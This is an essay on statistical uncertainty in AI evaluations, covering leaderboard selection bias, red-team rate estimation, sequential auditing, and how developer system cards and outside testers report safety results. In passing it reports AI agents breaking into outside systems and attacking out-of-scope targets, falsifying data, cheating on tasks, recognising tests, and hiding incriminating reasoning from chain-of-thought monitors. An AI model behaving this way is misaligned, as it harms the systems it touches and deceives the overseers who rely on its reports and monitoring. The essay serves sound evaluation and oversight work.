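"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows that chance alone can help a company on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In simulations, a company with a weaker family of models overtook a stronger competitor by testing several versions and keeping the best.

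LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes several of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It also correctly notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap between them is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company that keeps the higher score moves up the ranking whether or not the gap is significant.

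The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures depend on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary, and LMArena calls the chosen variance arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrive.

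The intervals that Singh and colleagues report for the identical copies, roughly ±21 points, imply a standard error of about 11 points. By that rough estimate, the best of 27 equally good versions would score a little over 20 points too high until new votes came in. That is well below 100 points but larger than the gap that put the identical copies four places apart. LMArena is also right that versions may really differ, in which case choosing the best one finds a better model and part of the gain is deserved.

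LMArena has since promised to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company tested more than 10 versions in parallel. New votes are the right remedy, but the 10-version threshold is lenient, because the best of ten equally good versions would score about 17 points too high at the same level of noise. Singh and colleagues want all private scores published permanently. The blogger Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply, a tweet, for not addressing whether companies could choose which score to publish.

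### Searching for bad behaviour

Safety researchers often deliberately try many scenarios until a model deceives, threatens or helps with something dangerous. If the claim is that the model can do this, they don't need to correct for the number of attempts, because one case that the judge labelled correctly is enough to show it.

Quoting a rate from the scenarios that a search turned up, however, can exaggerate how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers in every one of 1,000 scenarios, and researchers collect 20 answers in each. The worst scenario will probably show five or six bad answers, a rate of 25% or 30%. Reporting 25% for that scenario would exaggerate the true rate fivefold. If the researchers collected 200 new answers in the same scenario, they would find about ten bad ones, or 5%. They can search as widely as they like, as long as they use the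 search only to choose scenarios and the new answers to measure the rate.

Some claims look like existence claims but contain a rate, such as "There is a scenario in which the model misbehaves more than 20% of the time." One bad answer can't prove this claim, and the 1,000 scenarios above would seem to prove it even though it is false. A researcher who bases the claim on the search data has run 1,000 tests and needs to correct for them or retest.

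Stopping at the first failure causes a similar bias. If a tester sends prompts until one draws a harmful answer on the 40th try, reporting one failure in 40, or 2.5%, seems natural. But with a true rate of $p$, this estimate averages

$$\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

which for a true rate of 1% is 4.7%. The estimate is so high because early failures produce very large values, such as 100% if the first prompt succeeds. A first failure on the 40th prompt is compatible with any rate from 0.06% to 9%. A tester who wants a rate should fix the number of prompts in advance or continue until a fixed number of failures, say ten, and use a formula for that design.

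Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results can also create a false difference between two models. A researcher who tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will find a difference between identical models about 19% of the time. Doubling the sample once after a non-significant result and testing again raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* discloses that the dataset was enlarged for two results because their first p-values, 0.061 and 0.122, were inconclusive, which is a milder form of the same problem.

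### Tests that allow repeated looks

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep statistical tests valid when an auditor decides during the audit what to test next and when to stop. According to the paper, auditors often check only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this kind of testing, because an auditor who checks the p-value after every case, with no limit on the number of cases, will eventually reject any true claim.

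Their method treats an audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that a system answers correctly at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate in some group is really 70%. For each case, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result under the auditor's figure, divided by its probability under the developer's:

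- A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3, or about 1, so the bet is fair. If it is right more often, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the developer's claim at the 5% level whenever the stake reaches 20, regardless of how many times they looked or how they chose the groups. Four wrong answers in the first nine cases would bring the stake to 23.

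Being able to check the results at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. With three wrong answers in eight cases, an ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.04, but the stake is only about 8. The method also works for rare harm. If a developer claims at most one harmful answer in 1,000 and the auditor bets on one in 100, two harmful answers in the first 150 bring the stake to 26.

Zhou and colleagues call a group with a success rate below the threshold a failure mode. Finding one disproves the claim that the system is robust, but an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. They therefore add a second test of whether the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode. The auditor decides in advance how many cases to test, and the system can pass only after all of them have been tested. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully pass the system sooner. A pass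 is evidence of general robustness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a failure mode if one existed.

Their simulations show why that condition matters. They used a set of hard science questions to simulate systems with a weakness in chemistry, then ran each kind of audit 100 times. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed the weakness and passed the system. The tests were mathematically correct, since the system did pass those audits, but a reader could easily take the result as proof of robustness. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could find it in 15 to 25 cases, while one who had to learn where to look usually needed more.

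They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a threshold of 83%, an auditor that learned from earlier answers concentrated on the weak categories without being told each case's category. Such a sample can't be used to estimate the system's average accuracy, because the auditor picks hard cases.

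Neither experiment measured harmful behaviour, and the auditors were programs. Human red-teamers would also have to change how they work, because the guarantee requires the auditor to choose a group and then draw a case from it at random. A red-teamer who writes the hardest prompt they can think of isn't drawing from a group, and a system that is right 95% of the time in every sizeable group could fail many such prompts in a row. Those failures would still prove that the system can fail, but the stake would grow far faster than the bets allow, and we could conclude nothing about the developer's claim from its reaching 20.

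## How do developers and testing institutes report uncertainty?

Much of the evidence about the safety of leading models is published outside conference papers. Developers publish system cards, which report tests of a model at or near its release, and outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, write their own reports. The writers of these documents don't have to complete a conference checklist with questions about error bars.

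Kaur looked for harm rates in nine such documents, published up to 2025. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another, for example because several were answers to the same prompt. A reader can't calculate even the simplest confidence interval without both counts, and can't tell whether that interval is too narrow without knowing how the trials are related. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

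A larger review, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers the context of evaluations but not their statistics. It scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The reports did best on stating their limitations (1.30 on average), followed by what the testers had evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They did worst on the testers' access to the model (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Over all items, the seven reports by outside testers average 0.98 and the 13 by developers average 0.80. With so few reports, that gap is too small to show a difference between the groups, and the report with the highest average (1.44) was a developer's, Google's paper on Gemini 1.5.

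### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur's worked example comes from one of the nine documents, the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and found that four of its answers were more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one observation, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt was counted whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the four counted prompts had between 4 and 20 harmful answers, and the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24%, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.62%, but this divides a number of prompts by a number of answers.

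Even with the exact number of harmful answers, the interval would depend on how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated. If there were 20 harmful answers, all from the same four prompts, the binomial formula with $n = 1{,}640$ would give roughly 0.75% to 1.9%. But five answers that always agree carry no more information than one, so the correct interval would again be 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic noted that one of the flagged prompts had disrupted the model about half the time, which suggests that the correlation was strong but not perfect.

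Kaur argues that a claim about deployment is about the rate per answer, because users receive answers. That is right for a user who asks once, but the rate per prompt is a better guide when an attacker keeps trying, since it is close to a success rate over five attempts.

### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more of what Kaur was looking for, but the treatment varies from one section to the next:

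| Result | Information about uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Refusals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 95% confidence intervals |
| Tests of whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour | Error bars, and a rule for leaving out results with too few cases |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Exact counts: 34 and 73 flags in 54,218 tasks |
| Harmful side effects in realistic workplace tasks | Percentages to one decimal place |
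| Answers to health questions | Scores to one decimal place |

The health scores are the closest to a capability result in this part of the card, and OpenAI reports them no more rigorously than the safety results. Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. OpenAI gives no confidence interval for the 1.3-point gain, although it writes that the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models. On September 22, almost three weeks after release, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests, an error that a confidence interval would not have accounted for.

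Reporting rates to one decimal place can mislead, as the workplace results show. OpenAI tested each model with and without a policy that tells it when to ask the user for approval, and concluded that the policy reduced harmful outcomes further. The rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate rose slightly in two of the seven categories. Detecting a drop of 0.4 percentage points with 80% power would take about 30,000 tasks in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same tasks. A few hundred tasks would be enough to detect the much larger gap between Astra and the older models.

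OpenAI took past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had two models continue it. A language model acting as a monitor rated each continuation for severity. One model received 34 flags and the other 73. OpenAI did not report a significance test, but a reader can run one from the counts. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about two experiments in 10,000. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 70%, so OpenAI's "roughly half" is a fair description of the flags.

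It is harder to say whether Astra misbehaved half as often. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor noticed Astra's serious misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's, the two models would be equally misaligned. A difference that large seems unlikely, because many serious actions are visible without the reasoning, but a smaller one would still explain part of the gap.

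### Zero attacks out of how many?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test for the same kind of behaviour. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same test, perhaps at a different setting.

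The upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of attempts, which the text of the card omits. There must have been at least 75, because Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts and one success in 75 is the smallest sample that rounds to that percentage. A clean result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% if there were 75 attempts, or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

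More attempts would help less than this suggests, because OpenAI planted only two kinds of target, and a model could leave both alone and still attack a third. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It expanded its discussion of these limitations on September 9, six days after publishing the card.

In its monitoring tests, OpenAI leaves out some results if the test contained fewer than three cases of the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. The rule is sensible, but the threshold is very low. If a monitor catches three cases out of three, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 29% to 100%.

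### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Developers sometimes cite uncertainty to discount a decline but not to qualify a gain. OpenAI writes that Astra generally improved on Sol in tests with images and that a regression on hateful content "is not statistically significant". The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's election integrity results are slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". The same sentence reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, without mentioning a margin.

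A result within the margin of error could still reflect a real decline, and only an interval for the difference would show how large a decline is consistent with the data.

The pattern has exceptions. In its summary, Anthropic also reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and doesn't attribute the difference to noise. OpenAI dismisses some monitoring results that favour Astra, including one based on two cases the monitor missed in Sol's behaviour.

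Announcements report uncertainty less carefully than the cards do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut loading times across a web app. The exact 95% interval for that result is 87% to 99.9%, though it isn't clear whether the 40 are separate attempts or pages of one app. The main safety claim is that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, which isn't enough information to calculate an interval. Missing intervals matter less when the difference is large. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its hacking jailbreak tests and Sol 59%, a gap that would be statistically significant with only 25 independent prompts per model.

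### Precise counts from outside testers

The clearest counts in the Astra card come from outside organisations. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12% (exact interval about 9% to 15%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4% (interval 0.05% to 1.4%), a difference too large to be explained by chance.

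Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 10,000 runs make Astra's interval very narrow, from 0.10% to 0.27%, but they provide little evidence about how Astra would behave on other tasks. Apollo used only six test environments in all.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one, and Apollo had only three days for its work. The AI Security Institute gave a similar warning because Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. Both organisations published their reasons for doubt alongside the counts, and a reader who saw only the interval would be far too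 confident.

### Uncertainty around a threshold

Developers also use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. An interval helps with that decision only if the developer has said what score would change it. Discussing the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that scores on Anthropic's biological tests go up each time, but Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have triggered the next threshold.

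In one of those tests, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%, which is probably too narrow because participants worked in teams, and teammates are likely to share an opinion about the task. The figure also measures what participants believe would have happened without the model. Measuring the model's effect would require a comparison group working without it.

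The second example concerns research speed. Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. According to thezvi, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, later estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. That estimate refers to a different, internal model. But if the threshold is 2, a best guess of 1.9 with a range up to 3 doesn't justify stating confidently that the company is below it.

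### Ten attempts each

Tests of AI agents often have very small samples because each attempt is long and expensive. Suppose an institute gives two models ten attempts each at a simulated network attack. The first succeeds three times and the second six times, so the second appears twice as likely to succeed.

| | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
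| Second model | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare two counts this small. Given nine successes in total, it calculates how often they would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 if both models were equally good. There are 184,756 ways to pick which ten of the 20 attempts belong to the first model. In 34,166 of them (18.5%), the first model gets three or fewer successes. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 37%, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

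If the first model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the second would need to succeed in nine of ten for the difference to be statistically significant. To detect a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power, the institute would need about 42 attempts per model by the usual formula, and nearly 50 with Fisher's more cautious test.

The experiment still shows that both models can carry out the attack, which may be all that a government needs to know. The second model's true success rate is also probably higher, with a probability of about 90% if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. But the data don't support the claim that attack capability has doubled.

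### HiBayES

The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a statistical framework, with free software, for small evaluations whose results fall into groups. The institute says that solving a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, which keeps samples small. The usual shortcut is to average the attempts and run a t-test on the averages, which discards information about how the attempts are grouped and how much they vary.

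HiBayES instead fits one model to all the attempts at once. In a simple version, the probability $p$ of success on a question depends on an overall level, the question's domain and its subdomain:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_{\text{domain}} + b_{\text{subdomain}}$$

The logarithm keeps $p$ between 0 and 1 whatever values the terms on the right take. The model treats the domain effects as draws from one bell curve and estimates its width from the data. It does the same for the subdomain effects. If the domains behave alike, the curve is narrow, and the estimate for each domain moves towards the average.

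The model pulls estimates towards the average most strongly where there is least data. Suppose a system's true success rates in different domains average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Nine successes out of ten in a new domain would then give an estimate of about 70%, because a score that high probably involves some luck. Ninety out of 100 would give 86%. (These figures use the beta distribution from the previous sections, which makes the arithmetic easier.) Unlike a confidence interval, the model's 95% range contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the model's assumptions are right.

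In one of the institute's demonstrations, t-tests showed significant differences between two language models, while HiBayES showed no meaningful ones. The institute counts this in favour of HiBayES and may be right, but the method pulls estimates together whether or not the differences are real, and nobody knows the true differences on a real benchmark. Simulations with known answers, like those of Bowyer and colleagues, would be stronger evidence.

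Another demonstration used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, in which systems solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted these results better than one that didn't. This is an advantage over the usual formula, which fails when the success rate is 0% or 100%.

The institute also claims that HiBayES can compare many models without further statistical adjustment. This is reasonable for the models included in the analysis, because the method pulls the luckiest score back towards the average. It cannot correct for somebody testing ten versions of a model and entering only one. If two models each make ten attempts at a single task, the method also has no other tasks to learn from, and the result stays about as uncertain as it would be under Fisher's test.

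### METR's time horizons

METR reports how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, an AI agent can complete half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. It estimates how long people take on each task, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve of this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

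METR computes an interval with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families accounts for the similarity between related tasks.

In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has few tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, so the point where the curve crosses one half lies at the edge of the data, and the results of a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

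In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating on some tasks. The largest estimate is more than 23 times the smallest, a much wider spread than the sampling interval for Claude Mythos Preview. A bootstrap can't measure this uncertainty because every draw uses the same scoring rule. The three estimates would still disagree even if each had a narrow interval.

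Running more attempts wouldn't settle how to score the ones in which the model cheated, because the right rule depends on the question. Counting them as failures gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it may be too low, since a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Dropping them would bias the result upwards if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can satisfy the checker. This overstates what it can do without cheating, but may be the more relevant figure for someone worried about what the model will do to get a task accepted.

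## Which reporting rules exist, and what do critics say against them?

The main rule on statistical reporting in machine learning is one question on the NeurIPS checklist. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS requires authors to answer 16 questions about their paper, and the seventh is about error bars and statistical significance. If a paper omits the checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

Authors should answer yes if at least the experiments behind their main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state:

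- which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data
- how they calculated the error bars, for example with a formula or a bootstrap
- what they assumed, for example that errors follow a bell curve
- whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For 2 harmful answers out of 150, the usual formula gives an interval that starts at −0.5%.

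The source of variation is the most useful item on this list, because a careful reader can use it to work out which kinds of variation an error bar leaves out.

NeurIPS doesn't ask for a minimum number of runs, a power calculation or a correction for multiple comparisons. Its checklist does say, under limitations, that authors should consider whether they tested their approach with only a few runs. Under computing resources, it says they should disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. This is the closest the checklist comes to asking how many things they tried.

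In 2019, 36% of authors answered "not applicable" to the question on error bars. The guidelines for the current question reserve that answer for papers without experiments, but the general instructions in the same document also allow it when the information is "Not Available", so the same authors could give the same answer again.

Authors may also answer no. Since the checklist's first year, NeurIPS has called this "perfectly acceptable" as long as authors justify it, and it gives the example that error bars would take too much computing. Answering no is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in one set of reviewer guidelines it only tells reviewers to "feel free to use" it. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, connects statistics to the score more directly. Its 2026 review form lists gains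 without baselines or statistical rigour as an example of a contribution that is only "somewhat significant".

### Did checklists change what papers report?

The NeurIPS question comes from a checklist by the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, which NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The second version of her *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for an average and a measure of variation, such as error bars. NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged that its own checklist takes some of its exact wording from Pineau's. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) of NAACL, another language conference, went further by asking for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

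Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these checklists made error bars more common. The 2019 programme recorded what authors said about their papers, but there are no comparable answers from earlier years. Graph machine learning papers reported standard deviations far more often in 2022 than in 2017, which fits the timing of the checklists, but researchers could also have started repeating runs for other reasons. A convincing study would check papers for error bars before and after a conference adopted a checklist, and compare them with papers from a conference that didn't adopt one.

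### Three proposals for safety research

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes five extra checklist questions for papers that claim a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected against misuse. Authors would list each such claim and share the prompts and judging instructions, either publicly or with a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they would have to weaken the claim.

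One of the five questions is whether authors report a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. Reviewers would flag percentages reported without one and recommend a revision. Authors would also describe sources of uncertainty that an interval doesn't cover, such as the judge's errors, differences between the test and real use, and the chance that the model recognised the test.

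This is stricter than the current NeurIPS question, which covers only the main claims. But Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented paper to show how authors could comply without telling readers much. The paper's most important claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The claim contains no rate, so the question about numerical claims might not apply to it.

In the example, training also raises the refusal rate on part of HarmBench from 71% to 94%, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7 points for the gain. With one answer per prompt, an interval that narrow requires at least 510 prompts, even if both models answer the same ones, but HarmBench has only 400 text prompts. The numbers are invented, so the problem affects no real result, but a reviewer would need the number of prompts to notice it, not just the presence of an interval.

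The example handles the judge better. In it, an imaginary review panel notes that the judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and that the calculation left this out. With 2,400 prompts, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty of at most ±2 points, so the judge could easily be the larger source of error.

These questions would apply to few academic safety papers. They cover models trained with more than about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and papers that test for particular dangers, such as help with weapons or autonomous hacking. A paper about jailbreaking a small open model would usually be exempt.

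Kaur offers a template for reporting a test that found no harm. A developer would fill it in for each model and each kind of harm before using the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. If the prompts are related, the developer would report both the exact interval and one that accounts for the relationship.

The template also has entries for how often the testers would succeed against a model known to be dangerous and how often against an acceptable one. Both are necessary because a failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth if those rates are 90% and 10%, but only to a half if they are 90% and 80%. In the last entry, the developer would acknowledge which harms are too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out and name the other evidence it relies on.

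Kaur argues that developers already hold all the data they need, which is true of the counts but not always of these success rates.

Exact counts would prevent a common ambiguity. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" doesn't establish that no events occurred unless the developer gives the number of trials or the rounding rule. Two harmful answers on 520 prompts would round to 0%, but the upper limit on the true rate would be 1.2%, compared with 0.57% for zero harmful answers. The paper also found that developers count different things. One OpenAI result concerned repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A count is useful only if the developer also explains what one trial was.

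Navaie would add preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results. An author who has committed to one metric can't quietly switch to the best of ten afterwards. Under his code, authors have more duties when the stakes are higher. For exploratory work, they would label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a short list of what they don't know. For ordinary empirical claims, they would register a plan, report null results and provide what others need to repeat the work. Claims used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight of the code's principles.

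Navaie's scoring rubric is weaker than his principles. Two of the eight principles require preregistration, but the summary of the rubric doesn't mention it under either, so a paper could get full marks on both without preregistering. A third principle does require authors to specify their main outcomes in advance. Navaie also worries that authors will treat any reporting code as a box-ticking exercise, so he proposes random checks of published material and a lottery to decide which high-stakes claims an outside team must try to reproduce.

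The table applies each rule to the same result, a test in which a model gave no harmful answers on 520 prompts.

| Rule | What authors would add to "0 harmful answers on 520 prompts" | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | An interval, its method and assumptions, and the source of variation it covers | They can answer no and give a reason |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | An interval, plus the judge's errors, differences from real use and possible awareness of the test | Reviewers recommend a revision |
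| Kaur | Exact and dependence-aware intervals, and the testers' success rates against dangerous and acceptable models | Nothing, since the template is voluntary |
| Navaie | A plan registered before the test, a register of unknowns and a statement of the remaining risk | A low score, or rejection if a conference adopts the code |

Navaie calls his code a proposal, not "a validated intervention". He suggests testing it on a group of papers and comparing them with a control group, which NeurIPS did not do with its checklist.

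### Are error bars a ritual?

The computer scientist Ben Recht argued in 2025 that the statistical items on the NeurIPS checklist are arbitrary rules for gaining approval, and that nobody has shown that they improve papers. He thinks the big advances of the past 15 years came from researchers who tried what felt right. When a test has only a few dozen questions, he would rather look at the answers than calculate an interval. He also criticizes NeurIPS for asking authors to disclose the assumptions behind their error bars without requiring them to release their code.

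Recht is right that there is no good evidence that the checklist works. Looking at the answers is also enough to show that a model can do something, but not that it is three points better than another model.

His argument from history is harder to assess. Machine learning did make enormous progress without much statistical testing, but other researchers tried promising ideas on new problems and dropped those that failed, which served much the same purpose as significance testing. Many individual claims were still unreliable, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they recalculated published comparisons in reinforcement learning.

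Safety claims get less of this checking. Attackers try to break published defences, but if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, the people who build on it may never notice. A developer who wrongly believes the rate is ten times lower might discover the error only through an incident.

In response to the complaint about code, researchers who test a fixed model could, with little effort, publish the outcome for every prompt so that readers could calculate intervals and paired tests themselves. Even when the prompts are too dangerous to release, developers could number them and list which ones drew a harmful answer.

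### Large effects, high costs and early work

Some gaps are too large for luck to explain and don't need a test, but papers should still report the number of prompts because readers can't see this without it. A large gap can also come from something other than the attack. For example, two judges who rated the same answers differed by 93 points.

Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, which is a good reason not to do it. But that is a poor reason to leave out an interval over prompts, which can be calculated from the answers already collected. NeurIPS asks about both kinds of uncertainty in a single question, so authors without the compute for a second training run can answer no, give that reason, and omit the interval over prompts as well. Asking two separate questions would solve this.

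Critics also argue that strict rules would stifle early work, when researchers are still looking for ideas worth testing. NeurIPS (2026) now has a category for novel ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate, and Navaie's code requires little of exploratory papers. These concessions are reasonable as long as authors don't call a project exploratory in the methods section and then claim a firm finding in the abstract.

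*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026), a mainstream paper, is a good example of how to report a small study. Li built a method that learns which changes to a question make a language model answer wrongly, and compared it with choosing changes at random. In the last comparison, with four seeds and 96 answers per method, the new method found 14 apparent errors and random choice found 12. Li concludes that the evidence doesn't show the new method is better, and presents the testing procedure as the contribution.

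That wording is appropriate, because the study could not have ruled out a real advantage. Even if all 96 answers were independent, the new method would have needed a true error rate of about 29%, compared with 12.5% for random choice, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Requiring a significant result would have kept this paper out, whereas requiring an interval would have added a useful number to it.

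### When the main error is systematic

An interval can also give readers false confidence if it leaves out the largest source of error. *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* draws on Seryakov's experience as a particle physicist at CERN. Physicists distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from how they set up the measurement. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring a cube a thousand times with one of them would give a very precise answer that could still be wrong.

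His main example is an experiment with poker. He asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to play a fixed hand against an opponent, and changed only the opponent's first name. He collected 400 answers for each name and 1,000 without a name. His conclusion changed twice:

1. With one male and one female name, the model seemed to be sexist.
2. With ten names, it seemed to be biased for or against particular names. It played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma.
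3. When he raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to different names and sometimes changed direction.

With 400 answers, the 95% interval for each name is at most about ±5 percentage points. More answers would have narrowed the intervals in the first experiment but would not have shown that two names were too few. Some of the later changes may still be due to chance, since ten names at two temperatures make 20 comparisons with the baseline and Seryakov doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

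He recommends listing the choices that shouldn't affect the result, varying them, and either reporting the change as a second uncertainty or limiting the conclusion to the settings tested. If the two uncertainties are independent, a researcher can combine them as

$$\text{total} = \sqrt{\text{statistical}^2 + \text{systematic}^2}$$

In the GCG experiment by Beyer and colleagues, the choice of 100 requests gives an uncertainty of about ±8 points, and the reasonable settings they tried span about ±7. The combined uncertainty is ±11, and adding requests can't bring it below ±7. It is better to report the two numbers separately, since only the first shrinks with more requests. The second is also much less reliable, because it depends on which settings the researchers thought to vary.

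Economists have the same problem. Menkveld (2021) writes in *Nonstandard Errors I* that large samples give precise estimates only if researchers agree on how to measure what interests them. An interval may also remain too narrow after its statistical error is corrected. *What is a standard error?*, a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes an example from 2023 with 46 successive measurements that averaged 67.1. Allowing for the similarity between neighbouring measurements widened the interval by half, to ±0.3, but the writer still considered it too narrow because it didn't account for possible bias.

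Seryakov presents his post as an extension of Miller's paper on statistical error bars, and he doesn't conclude that researchers should drop them. Omitting the bars would leave the systematic error in place and also hide the statistical error. It is better to state what the bars cover, as NeurIPS requires, and what they leave out, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. Seryakov accepts that the extra experiments may take ten times as long, but argues that wrong conclusions are worse. That is plausible for a claim that a model is safe to release, but less so for a workshop paper about poker.

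### Standard errors or 95% intervals in charts?

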